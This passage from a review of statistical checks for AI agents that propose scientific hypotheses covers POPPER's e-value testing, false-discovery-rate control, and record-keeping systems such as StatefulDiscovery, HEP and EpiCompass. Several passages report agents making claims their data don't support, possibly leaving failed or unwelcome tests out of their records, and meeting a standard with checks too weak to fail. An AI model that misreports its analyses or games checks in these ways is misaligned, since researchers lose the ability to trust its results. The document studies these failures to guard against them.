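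5. **Stopping.** The system accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α, and otherwise continues up to a maximum number of tests. A last agent reports "True" or "False".

In the ZAP70 run, the first test gave p = 1.0 and a product of 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088 and raised the product to 2.67. The third failed, and the fourth gave p = 0.00047 and a final product of 30.78, well above the 10 needed at α = 0.1. This product fits the formula only if the failed test counted as an e-value of 0.5. Leaving that test out would give about 61, which is also above the threshold.

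The word "False" can mislead the next agent in a pipeline. The instructions require it whenever the tests fail to reject the null, so it applies to hypotheses tested on too little data as well as to wrong ones.

### POPPER's error rates and power

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on two benchmarks. DiscoveryBench has 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, including sociology, economics and biology. TargetVal has hypotheses that particular genes regulate interleukin-2 (IL-2) or interferon-gamma (IFN-γ), and uses 22 tables with about 85 million records. The researchers took 20 of these hypotheses from gene-editing experiments and treated them as true. They created false hypotheses by shuffling columns of the data, which destroys any real relationship.

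They set α at 0.1 and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with up to three tests per hypothesis on DiscoveryBench and five on TargetVal. *Power* is the share of true hypotheses that a method accepts. The table gives averages over five runs, in per cent:

| Method | False positives: DiscoveryBench | IL-2 | IFN-γ | Power: DiscoveryBench | IL-2 | IFN-γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 63.8 | 58.0 | 59.1 |
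| No relevance check | 13.4 | 34.0 | 30.0 | 61.0 | 89.7 | 71.7 |
| Code written in one go | 14.0 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 54.4 | 52.6 | 45.0 |
| Fisher's method, not e-values | 31.1 | 26.4 | 17.3 | 74.1 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| LLM estimates the evidence | 15.2 | 1.6 | 18.0 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 35.7 |
| Single agent (ReAct) | 7.8 | 0 | 0 | 38.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Single agent with self-critique | 11.7 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 47.6 | 18.3 | 6.7 |

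POPPER's false positive rate stayed close to the 10% limit, and it accepted far more true hypotheses than the single agents did. Removing the relevance check roughly quadrupled the false positives on the IL-2 task. Replacing the e-values with Fisher's method also raised the error rate. Even with perfectly valid, independent p-values, stopping as soon as Fisher's combined p-value fell below 0.1 would produce about 18% false positives with up to three tests and 22% with up to five.

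A similar calculation for POPPER suggests that its error rates don't show the statistical guarantee working, although the paper treats them as a success. If all its p-values were valid and independent, its false-positive rate would be only about 1% with up to three tests and 2% with up to five. These rates would be so low because the 1/α threshold has to protect against an endless series of tests, which makes it very strict for a short one, as *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) explains. POPPER's measured rates are four to ten times higher, so its agents must often have produced invalid p-values or broken another condition, and the threshold's extra strictness offset the errors.

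With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, POPPER accepted 78% of the false IL-2 hypotheses under the same nominal 10% limit. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, it accepted 3.1%, but power fell to 33.6%. These are all 2024 models, and current ones may do better, but anyone using POPPER should measure its error rate on shuffled data with their own model.

Huang and colleagues also compared POPPER with nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians, who each worked on two IL-2 hypotheses. Error rate and power did not differ significantly, but POPPER was 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. The comparison included only nine true and nine false hypotheses, too few to detect anything but a very large difference, and two of the nine participants described themselves as beginners in hypothesis testing. It is good evidence that POPPER saves time but weak evidence that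 it is as accurate as an expert.

### Where the guarantee fails

Ville's inequality is a theorem, so if the error rate exceeds its bound, one of its conditions has failed. The conference version of *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* says that an arbitrary LLM doesn't naturally satisfy these conditions.

**Invalid p-values.** The formula 0.5/√p turns a wrong p-value into a wrong e-value. In one false positive, the design agent proposed a reasonable test of whether genetic variants near the gene RAB39A affect traits related to interleukin-2. The second agent instead looked up whether variants affect the activity of RAB39A, and returned a highly significant p-value for the wrong question. When the researchers used o1 to classify 128 failed runs, misread p-values were the most common problem, at 35.9%. The poor results that Miao and colleagues found on P-Bench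 suggest that the problem isn't limited to POPPER.

**Overlapping data.** POPPER's instructions tell the design agent to avoid redundant tests but don't require each test to use different rows. Each DiscoveryBench hypothesis comes with its own datasets, so several tests may well use the same ones. The model may also have seen a public dataset during training and memorized which tests would be significant. The conference version warns that this could lead to "severe p-hacking" and recommends data that the model is less likely to have seen.

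Leaving a failed attempt out of the sequence of tests is harmless if the code could never have run. But if attempts fail more often when the result would have been disappointing, the remaining e-values are too high on average. Giving every failed attempt an e-value of 0.5, as the ZAP70 run appears to have done, is safer.

**Sub-nulls that don't follow from the main null.** The false-positive guarantee requires every sub-null to be true if the main null is true. The ZAP70 example probably violates this. Tissues differ in how many immune cells they contain, so genes active in immune cells will tend to correlate across tissues even if neither regulates the other. The correlation test could therefore reject its null even when ZAP70 has no effect on interleukin-2.

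The relevance check is supposed to prevent this, but its scoring guide is based on how strongly a test bears on the hypothesis. The correlation test is clearly relevant, yet it can come out positive when the hypothesis is false. Human raters also rated fewer proposals as strongly relevant than the checker did (77% against about 85%).

The benchmark can't measure how often this happens in practice, because shuffling a column removes its correlations with all the other columns, including those caused by differences between tissues. The false-positive rates in the table apply to data without these correlations, and the rate of false causal claims in real data could be much higher.

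More data would make this problem worse. In the earlier example where ring size explained the difference between compounds with and without X, each new batch from the same source would show the difference again. The product of e-values would keep growing, and the pipeline would report stronger and stronger evidence for a rule that doesn't work. Testing on matched pairs would fix this, because the null hypothesis would then be that adding X changes nothing.

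Correctly rejecting a null hypothesis does not by itself show why an effect occurs. If the product of the e-values from batches of matched pairs exceeds 20, the agent has good evidence that adding X changes the band gap, but not that X does so by drawing electrons from the ring. Testing that mechanism requires a null hypothesis that is false only if electrons move as proposed.

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) praises POPPER for turning agents into critics but notes that POPPER has so far worked only with existing databases. The paper calls for agents to design new experiments for which the favoured explanation and its rivals predict different outcomes. Huang and colleagues say that POPPER could work with laboratory experiments and collecting new data might make the conditions easier to meet.

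### Hundreds of hypotheses

POPPER limits the error rate for each hypothesis separately. Suppose a pipeline gives it 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. At its measured rates on the IL-2 task, it would accept 58 of the true ones and 74 of the 900 false ones, so 56% of the hypotheses it accepted would be false. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but leave it to future work.

The share that matters to someone choosing which rules to test is the *false discovery rate* (FDR), the expected proportion of accepted hypotheses that are false. Several procedures control it:

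| Procedure | Uses | When it decides | Dependence between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini–Hochberg | p-values | After all tests | Only some forms |
| LORD | p-values | After each test | Null p-values must be independent of the rest |
| e-BH | e-values | After all tests | Any |
| e-LOND | e-values | After each test | Any |

LORD treats the error rate as a budget. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, built it into a system for automated research, where test number t has the threshold

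$$\alpha_t = \gamma_t W_0 + (\alpha - W_0)\sum_{j:\,\tau_j<t}\gamma_{t-\tau_j}$$

Here W₀ is the starting budget, τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the positions of earlier discoveries, and the weights γ add up to 1. Each discovery adds α − W₀ to the budget. The weights spread this amount over later tests, with the largest share going to the next one. A long run without discoveries makes the thresholds very small.

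In Sargsyan's example, α is 0.05 and W₀ is 0.005. The first p-value, 0.00009, is below the first threshold of 0.00027, so it counts as a discovery. This discovery raises the second threshold to 0.00247. The second p-value, 0.048, is above that threshold, although it would have passed an ordinary test at 0.05.

In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, testing each at 0.05 produced an FDR of 41%, while LORD kept it near 1%. That is far below the 5% target, so the procedure was probably stricter than necessary and may have missed real effects. Sargsyan's software also prevents an agent from running a test without updating the budget.

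LORD's independence requirement is a problem for a pipeline that tests many features on the same molecules. E-values avoid it. *Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023) proves that e-LOND controls the FDR after every test, however the e-values depend on one another. If the pipeline can wait until the end, it can use e-BH, the e-value version of Benjamini–Hochberg. For K hypotheses, this procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value satisfies

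$$e_{(k)} \ge \frac{K}{k\,\alpha}$$

and accepts the k hypotheses with the largest e-values. With 100 hypotheses and α = 0.1, accepting ten requires each of them to have an e-value of at least 100.

Huang and colleagues suggest combining POPPER with e-BH, but POPPER stops testing a hypothesis once the product of its e-values reaches 10. In a set of 100 hypotheses, even the ZAP70 result, at 30.78, would pass e-BH only if at least 32 of the others had e-values about as high. To use e-BH, POPPER would have to test promising hypotheses for longer.

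*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested e-BH with real agents. The agents looked for patterns in the output of other AI models, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. This isn't materials science, but the agents also proposed general rules from limited data. Without statistical tests, the FDR was between 40% and 95%, depending on the method. The researchers then reserved half of each method's queries for testing its proposals on new data and applied e-BH with a 10% target. The FDR fell to around the target on average, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries. The FDR stayed above 10% on some tasks, possibly because some proposals were too vague to test properly.

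Part of that loss comes from setting a maximum number of hypotheses before starting. If a pipeline allows for 200 and tests only 50, every threshold is four times higher than it needs to be. Madras and colleagues therefore developed DISCO, which uses the number actually tested but must restrict what the agent can see. In the standard version, the agent that chooses the next hypothesis sees only the broad range of each e-value, never the data. The system also stops testing a hypothesis after a set number of rounds or once its e-value is high enough. DISCO found more true patterns than the alternatives with the same 10% target.

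No list of true patterns existed for these models, so the researchers estimated the FDR by testing each discovery again with 100 new queries. They also tried POPPER's rule, which accepts each hypothesis as soon as its e-value passes 1/α. The rule failed to control the FDR in simulations where true patterns were rare. It did reasonably well with real models, and the researchers suggest it as an option for users who don't need a guarantee. A pipeline's developers rarely know in advance how many of its hypotheses are true, so they can't tell which case applies.

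## Keeping each claim tied to its evidence

Correcting for multiple testing requires knowing how many tests the agent ran, including the ones that found nothing. Readers can't determine this number from the ChemNavigator paper. Each design rule therefore needs a record that stays with it through the pipeline, with enough detail for someone else to repeat the analysis and judge whether the rule's wording matches the analysis.

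### A record for one rule

Suppose an agent writes matched pairs of compounds that differ only in group X and calculates their band gaps with a fast, approximate method. The record for the resulting rule might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In aromatic compounds with up to three rings, replacing a hydrogen atom with X lowers the band gap. |
| Data | Pair table, version 3, with its file hash. The agent wrote 43 pairs. Calculations failed for three, leaving 40. |
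| Code | Script and software versions, plus the instructions the agent received |
| Main test | Paired t-test, chosen before the calculations. Mean change −0.20 eV, 95% interval −0.33 to −0.07, p = 0.003. |
| Other tests | Change in the HOMO: no clear effect. Twelve further pairs with four rings: no clear effect on the gap. |
| Rival explanations | Ring size: both compounds in a pair have the same rings, so it can't explain the difference. Error in the fast method: still open. |
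| Robustness check | Ten pairs recalculated with a slower, more accurate method. Mean change −0.12 eV, 95% interval −0.41 to +0.17. |
| Status | Partly supported |
| Scope | Calculated gaps only. No laboratory measurements. |
| Next step | Recalculate the other 30 pairs with the slower method. |

A file hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. If anyone changes a value in the table, the hash changes too, so a reader can confirm that the data are the ones the agent used.

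Readers need the entry for other tests to judge how strong the main result is. With three tests in total, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.017, and p = 0.003 passes. If the agent had screened 130 features and recorded only this one, the threshold should have been about 0.0004, and the reader could not tell that the result had failed it. The software that runs the code should write this entry instead of the agent, which may leave out tests that seem unimportant.

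### When a check is inconclusive

The robustness check in this record neither confirms nor refutes the rule, because its interval includes both a drop of 0.20 eV and no change. Even if the true drop is 0.20 eV, ten pairs have only about a 30% chance of giving p < 0.05 when the changes have a standard deviation of 0.4 eV.

The wording of the rule should depend on the result of the check:

| Interval from the slower method | Wording of the rule |
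|---|---|
| −0.30 to −0.08 eV | Replacing hydrogen with X lowers the calculated gap, according to both methods. |
| −0.41 to +0.17 eV | Replacing hydrogen with X lowers the gap according to the fast method. The slower method has neither confirmed this nor ruled it out. |
| −0.04 to +0.05 eV | The fast method predicts a drop that the slower method doesn't reproduce. Don't use X to lower the gap. |

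Summaries tend to drop phrases like the caveat in the middle row. If the status is a separate field, ordinary code can add the caveat every time an agent quotes the rule. The status also helps to choose the next step. Recalculating the other 30 pairs would raise the chance of detecting the effect to almost 90%.

### StatefulDiscovery's records

Chen, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stateful Discovery*, describe a system that keeps similar records while it explores a dataset. Like AutoDiscovery, it starts without a research question. It stores seven kinds of object, which the paper illustrates with data on reading speed and dyslexia:

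| Object | Example |
|---|---|
| Pattern | Faster reading goes with a larger drop in accuracy in dyslexic readers than in others. |
| Investigation | Are dyslexic readers more vulnerable to errors when they speed up? |
| Hypothesis set | The main hypothesis, plus the possibility that page differences, sample size or the spread of speeds explains the pattern |
| Query | Fit a model in which the effect of speed depends on dyslexia, test for page effects and bootstrap the result. |
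| Evidence | A significant effect, no sign that pages explain it, and an inconclusive bootstrap |
| Investigation status | Partly supported, so the claim stays cautious |
| Frontier state | Keep the cautious claim and leave the wider mechanism for later. |

(A bootstrap repeats the analysis on many random resamples of the data to see how much the result varies.)

The agent alternates between two decisions. To choose what to investigate, it reads the priority of each pattern, the status of the current investigation, any warnings and the remaining budget. It then opens a new investigation, adds a pattern to an existing one, continues or abandons the current one, switches to another, or stops.

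After each set of analyses, the agent checks sample sizes and reported numbers against the code's output, and checks that the code ran the intended test. It then gives each hypothesis one of four verdicts:

- **Support:** the evidence fits, the checks pass and rival explanations fit less well.
- **Weaken:** the evidence is partial, depends on analytic choices or fits a rival better.
- **Refute:** the evidence contradicts the hypothesis, or a rival is clearly better supported.
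- **Inconclusive:** the evidence is insufficient, flawed or ambiguous.

Any warning limits the agent's confidence in a hypothesis to 0.6. Before each analysis, the agent also writes down the result it expects, which makes it harder to present a surprise as a successful prediction. But these rules are instructions to the same underlying model that proposes the hypotheses, so the system depends on the model to follow them.

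### Forty tasks without an answer key

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 40 datasets from three benchmarks, covering biology, social science and other fields. They removed the benchmarks' questions and answers and let each system run code up to 40 times per dataset. All the systems used the model Qwen3.5-plus.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored every claim from 1 to 5 for support (how well the code's output backs it) and value (how much it adds to a simple first analysis). Claims with at least 4 on both counted as high-quality. The same judge also compared whole sets of claims from two systems:

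| System | Mean support | Mean value | Claims | High-quality claims | StatefulDiscovery preferred / tie / other preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agent | 4.22 | 2.47 | 381 | 47 (12.3%) | 25 / 6 / 9 |
| AutoDiscovery | 3.70 | 2.59 | 387 | 36 (9.3%) | 32 / 6 / 2 |
| OpenEvolve | 4.78 | 1.44 | 351 | 16 (4.6%) | 40 / 0 / 0 |
| SAGA | 3.80 | 2.66 | 250 | 52 (20.8%) | 31 / 7 / 2 |
| StatefulDiscovery | 3.76 | 3.09 | 261 | 64 (24.5%) | n/a |

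The raw agent had the same model and tools but no stored records. OpenEvolve repeatedly modifies analysis programs and keeps those that score well. SAGA revises its objectives as it searches.

The paper's introduction gives StatefulDiscovery's lead over SAGA in high-quality claims as 23% in one passage and 6.25 percentage points in another. The table supports the 23%, with 64 high-quality claims against SAGA's 52. The difference in rates is 3.7 points, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.3, even if the claims are independent). The 6.25 may come from a different way of averaging, since the unweighted average difference across the three benchmarks is 6.2 points. The lead also varies by field, and on the 21 biology datasets SAGA produced more high-quality claims than StatefulDiscovery (37 to 33).

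The preference for StatefulDiscovery over SAGA on 31 of 40 datasets is more convincing. A second judge, GPT-5.5, preferred StatefulDiscovery on 27 datasets and SAGA on seven. But the judges had to choose the more valuable set of claims, and support from the evidence was only one consideration.

StatefulDiscovery's main advantage is value. Its mean support is lower than the raw agent's, because it makes bolder claims that are harder to support. Chen and colleagues added the system's parts one at a time to find out what each contributes:

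| Version | Mean support | Mean value | Claims | High-quality claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agent | 4.22 | 2.47 | 381 | 47 |
| + stored patterns | 3.52 | 2.63 | 283 | 39 |
| + hypothesis sets | 3.18 | 3.23 | 277 | 62 |
| + verdicts | 3.63 | 3.11 | 142 | 38 |
| + choice of what to investigate | 3.76 | 3.09 | 261 | 64 |

Requiring the agent to write down rival explanations produced most of the gain in high-quality claims, but it also reduced support to its lowest level. The verdicts raised support again and roughly halved the total number of claims, but they also cut the number of high-quality claims from 62 to 38. Letting the agent use the verdicts to choose its next investigation restored the number of high-quality claims without lowering support.

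The judge's scores don't show whether any of these claims are true. The judge scored support from a description of the dataset, the claim and the code's output. If the code had averaged −1 placeholders as if they were real band gaps, a claim that matched the output could still have scored 5. Two human annotators scored 120 claims for support in the same way, and the judge's score was within one point of their average 86% of the time. That is reasonable agreement on a five-point scale, but a one-point error can move a claim across the threshold of 4.

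Chen and colleagues ran one test with known answers. A version of the system with hypothesis sets and verdicts got 40 of 50 biology questions right (80%), compared with 38 (76%) for the raw agent. Records may help more when the agent has to choose its own questions, but nobody has tested that against known answers.

One dataset, which contains hurricanes' names and death tolls, shows why writing down rival explanations is useful. Storms with more feminine names appear to be deadlier, and StatefulDiscovery linked this to a period in the 1960s when all the names were female and several storms were catastrophic. AutoDiscovery instead ranked separate hypotheses by surprise. A hypothesis that property damage has a U-shaped relationship with a name's femininity ranked highly because the results had lowered the model's belief in it from 0.73 to 0.26. But StatefulDiscovery also concluded that the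 pattern was due to random clustering and "not a causal mechanism", which is probably right but stronger than an observational dataset can establish.

### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

StatefulDiscovery relies on the model to follow its rules, while *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) proposes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP), which enforces some rules in software. HEP stores each hypothesis in a registry with a predicted observation, its parent hypotheses and a belief, which is the agent's stated probability that the hypothesis is true. The registry never deletes or overwrites an entry.

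The agent can propose a hypothesis from scratch, take inspiration from an existing one, refine one into a narrower or corrected version, or merge several into one. Each hypothesis being refined or merged must already have a verdict or at least one piece of evidence, so the agent can't build a chain of untested ideas.

The agent can change its belief in a hypothesis only by attaching new evidence and giving a reason. The software allows the verdict "supported" only at a belief of 0.8 or more and "refuted" only at 0.2 or less. The agent can also mark as "dormant" any hypothesis it can't test further.

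Takahara and Mizoguchi gave the agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, three families of compounds. It had to find out which crystal structure a particular simulation model prefers for each compound, and explain the pattern. The simulation model was a machine-learned interatomic potential, which estimates the energy of an arrangement of atoms much faster than quantum chemistry can. These are the final rules:

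| Family | Rule in brief | Final belief |
|---|---|---|
| Oxides with two oxygen atoms per atom of another element A | First check whether A forms molecules (carbon, sulphur), then whether it has a lone electron pair (selenium, tellurium), then whether it is an f-block element such as cerium. Otherwise the size of A decides. | 0.97 |
| Double perovskites (oxides with two kinds of metal on equivalent sites) | The difference in charge between the two metals mainly decides how they are ordered. Size and bonding refine this, with some exceptions. | 0.96 |
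| Compounds of a transition metal with one atom of an element such as sulphur or arsenic | The nickel arsenide structure is the default, with exceptions for certain metals and bonds. | 0.90 |

The agent sets its own belief values, and no formula connects them to the evidence. It also decides whether its own calculations are trustworthy enough to count. Takahara and Mizoguchi report that the agent verified each rule by predicting structures for compounds it hadn't yet examined. This is a good test, but they don't report how many predictions were right, so a belief of 0.97 can't be read as 97% accuracy.

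The records do show some hypotheses losing support. For the double perovskites, the agent gave a probability of 0.5 to a textbook mechanism based on how electrons distort the crystal. The evidence lowered this to 0.14. The agent then proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18. Anyone reading the final rule can look up both failed hypotheses.

Every hypothesis with a starting belief above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have been right about these hypotheses or may not have tested them severely enough. Merged hypotheses had an average starting belief of 0.81, just above the threshold for "supported", so the threshold alone doesn't ensure that a merged rule faces a difficult test of its own.

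An agent without HEP spent 83% of its recorded reasoning steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief. The comparison with an agent that used HEP (three runs each) shows that HEP makes an agent write down its beliefs, but the study didn't compare the accuracy of the two agents' rules.

HEP also needs a strong model. With GPT-5.5, the agent produced an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run on the first family of oxides and either reached a verdict on each one or set it aside. It produced 6.7 with GPT-5.4-mini, leaving 36% open, and four with GPT-4.1. In one of the three GPT-4.1 runs, the agent did the calculations but attached no results to its hypotheses.

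Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that even a perfectly tested rule from this study would describe only the simulation model. They have not yet compared the rules with real crystals. A pipeline should record this limit in the scope field. Otherwise, "the potential favors the nickel arsenide structure" can easily become "the compound has the nickel arsenide structure" in the next agent's summary.

### Checking a hypothesis against every earlier experiment

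HEP's agent decides for itself whether evidence supports a hypothesis. EpiCompass, the system in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), leaves less of this judgment to the agent. Each hypothesis is a formula that a computer can run. After every experiment, the system recalculates each formula's predictions for all the experiments so far and marks each experiment as supporting the formula, conflicting with it or neither. For enzyme reactions, a prediction within 6% of the measurement counts as support. The model then divides its belief among the hypotheses.

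EpiCompass also gives the agent a list of open directions:

- experiments that none of the hypotheses explains
- inputs that the agent has never varied, or has tried at only two values
- pairs of hypotheses that agree on every experiment so far

For each new hypothesis, the model writes four candidates and selects one that fits the evidence and suggests a promising direction. When the agent first submits an answer, it receives the full record and can revise the answer, run more experiments or resubmit it unchanged.

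The list could be very useful for design rules. If every compound with X had large rings, the list would show that no experiment separates "X lowers the gap" from "large rings lower the gap", but only if an agent had already proposed the ring-size hypothesis.

Yu and colleagues tested EpiCompass on problems with known answers. NewtonBench asks agents to discover altered laws of physics, and ActiveSciBench-Chem asks for the laws that govern the speed of enzyme reactions. The table gives the percentage of correct laws:

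| Benchmark and model | Plain agent (ReAct) | Four candidates, no record | Adapted POPPER | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewtonBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6 | 49.9 | 53.7 | 60.9 |
| NewtonBench, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7 | 40.3 | 44.2 | 53.0 |
| NewtonBench, Muse Glimmer 30B | 66.5 | 67.0 | 66.5 | 72.1 |
| Enzymes, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.2 | 61.7 | 75.3 | 79.0 |
| Enzymes, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.7 | 80.2 | 70.4 | 90.1 |
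| Enzymes, Muse Glimmer 30B | 69.1 | 70.4 | 67.9 | 85.2 |

EpiCompass did best in every row. Some of the gaps are small (the gap between 90.1% and 87.7% is two of the 81 enzyme tasks), but the consistency is good evidence that the method helps. Without the belief updates, accuracy with Flash-Lite fell from 79.0% to 67.9% on the enzyme tasks and from 60.9% to 57.7% on NewtonBench.

Yu and colleagues classified the mistakes in 243 NewtonBench runs for each method. With a complete record available, the agent made claims that its own data didn't support in 19.8% of runs, down from 25.1%. It failed to revise a belief after recognising contrary evidence in 9.5% of runs, down from 15.7%. The first drop could be due to chance, and the second is of borderline statistical significance.

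Better predictions also didn't always come with better explanations. On a third benchmark, which simulates worlds with unfamiliar physics, EpiCompass with Gemini 3.7 Flash had a tenth of the plain agent's prediction error, but its explanations scored slightly lower, at 0.51 out of 1 compared with 0.54.

These benchmarks suit the method because the answers are formulas and the experiments are simulations with little or no noise. A pipeline could still use the main idea by writing each rule as a numerical prediction. Code can compare "X lowers the gap by 0.1 to 0.3 eV" with every new pair, but "X is beneficial" is too vague to check this way.

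### The falsification-first standard

EpiCompass has the agent question its answer once, at the end. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* proposes a falsification-first standard, under which every claim is incomplete until it comes with the best attempt to prove it wrong. The agent has to propose other explanations and run checks that the claim should fail if it results from confounding, biased selection, measurement error or an arbitrary analytic choice. Journals would require a package that reruns the analysis and would encourage reviewers to use an agent to try to refute the main claim. A claim would count as a hypothesis, not a publishable conclusion, until an experiment confirms it.

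The argument for the standard is mostly about time and effort. Scientists already knew they should try to refute their own claims, but this took time they could have spent on the next paper. If agents can produce analyses with almost no effort, they can produce refutation attempts just as easily, so there is less excuse for leaving them out.

Chen and colleagues' figures broadly support this for reanalysis. StatefulDiscovery cost $0.55 and took 42 minutes per dataset, compared with $0.22 and 23 minutes for the raw agent. Even the higher cost is trivial compared with that of a week of laboratory work. The argument is weaker for the new experiments the paper also calls for, because laboratory tests are still slow and expensive.

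More checks also mean more false alarms. If an agent runs 20 independent checks on each claim, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a true claim, then rejecting claims after any failed check will reject most true ones. The pipeline should therefore specify in advance which checks matter and how badly a claim must fail them to be rejected.

An agent could also nominally meet the standard by running checks that almost any claim would pass. For example, a check that fails a claim only if it finds a significant contradiction is easy to pass when it uses just ten pairs of molecules. Recording each check's chance of detecting a real problem would show which checks are this weak.

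### What a complete record can't show

A record can show that an agent ran a test correctly and reported it honestly, but not that it chose the right test. In the earlier dataset where ring size explained the effect of X, the record could contain the exact data, working code and every comparison the agent tried, including any it discarded. If the agent never thought of ring size, the list of rival explanations would still look complete.

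*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* shows how two carefully documented analyses can reach different conclusions. Two agents analysed the same US health survey for a link between vitamin D and depression, which the survey scores from 0 to 27. One agent had to produce an analysis consistent with a link, and the other had to produce one consistent with no link. Both had to make defensible choices and log each one. If the first result didn't fit the assigned conclusion, the agent could try one more specification.

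The first agent was told to use survey weights and adjust for income, education and several other factors. It found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for each additional 10 nanomoles per litre of vitamin D (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower). The second agent was told to run an unweighted analysis with minimal adjustment, and it found no association.

The paper presents these conclusions as conflicting, but the agents used different units, with the second reporting its result per single nanomole. In matching units, the second agent's interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. Most of the conflict came from describing the second agent's inconclusive result as "no association". A record with consistent units and an "inconclusive" status would have prevented that mistake.

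The same record would not show whether taking vitamin D reduces depression. People with depression may spend less time outdoors, which would lower their vitamin D and produce the same association. Testing the effect would require a trial that gives vitamin D to a random half of the participants, which neither agent could run on survey data.
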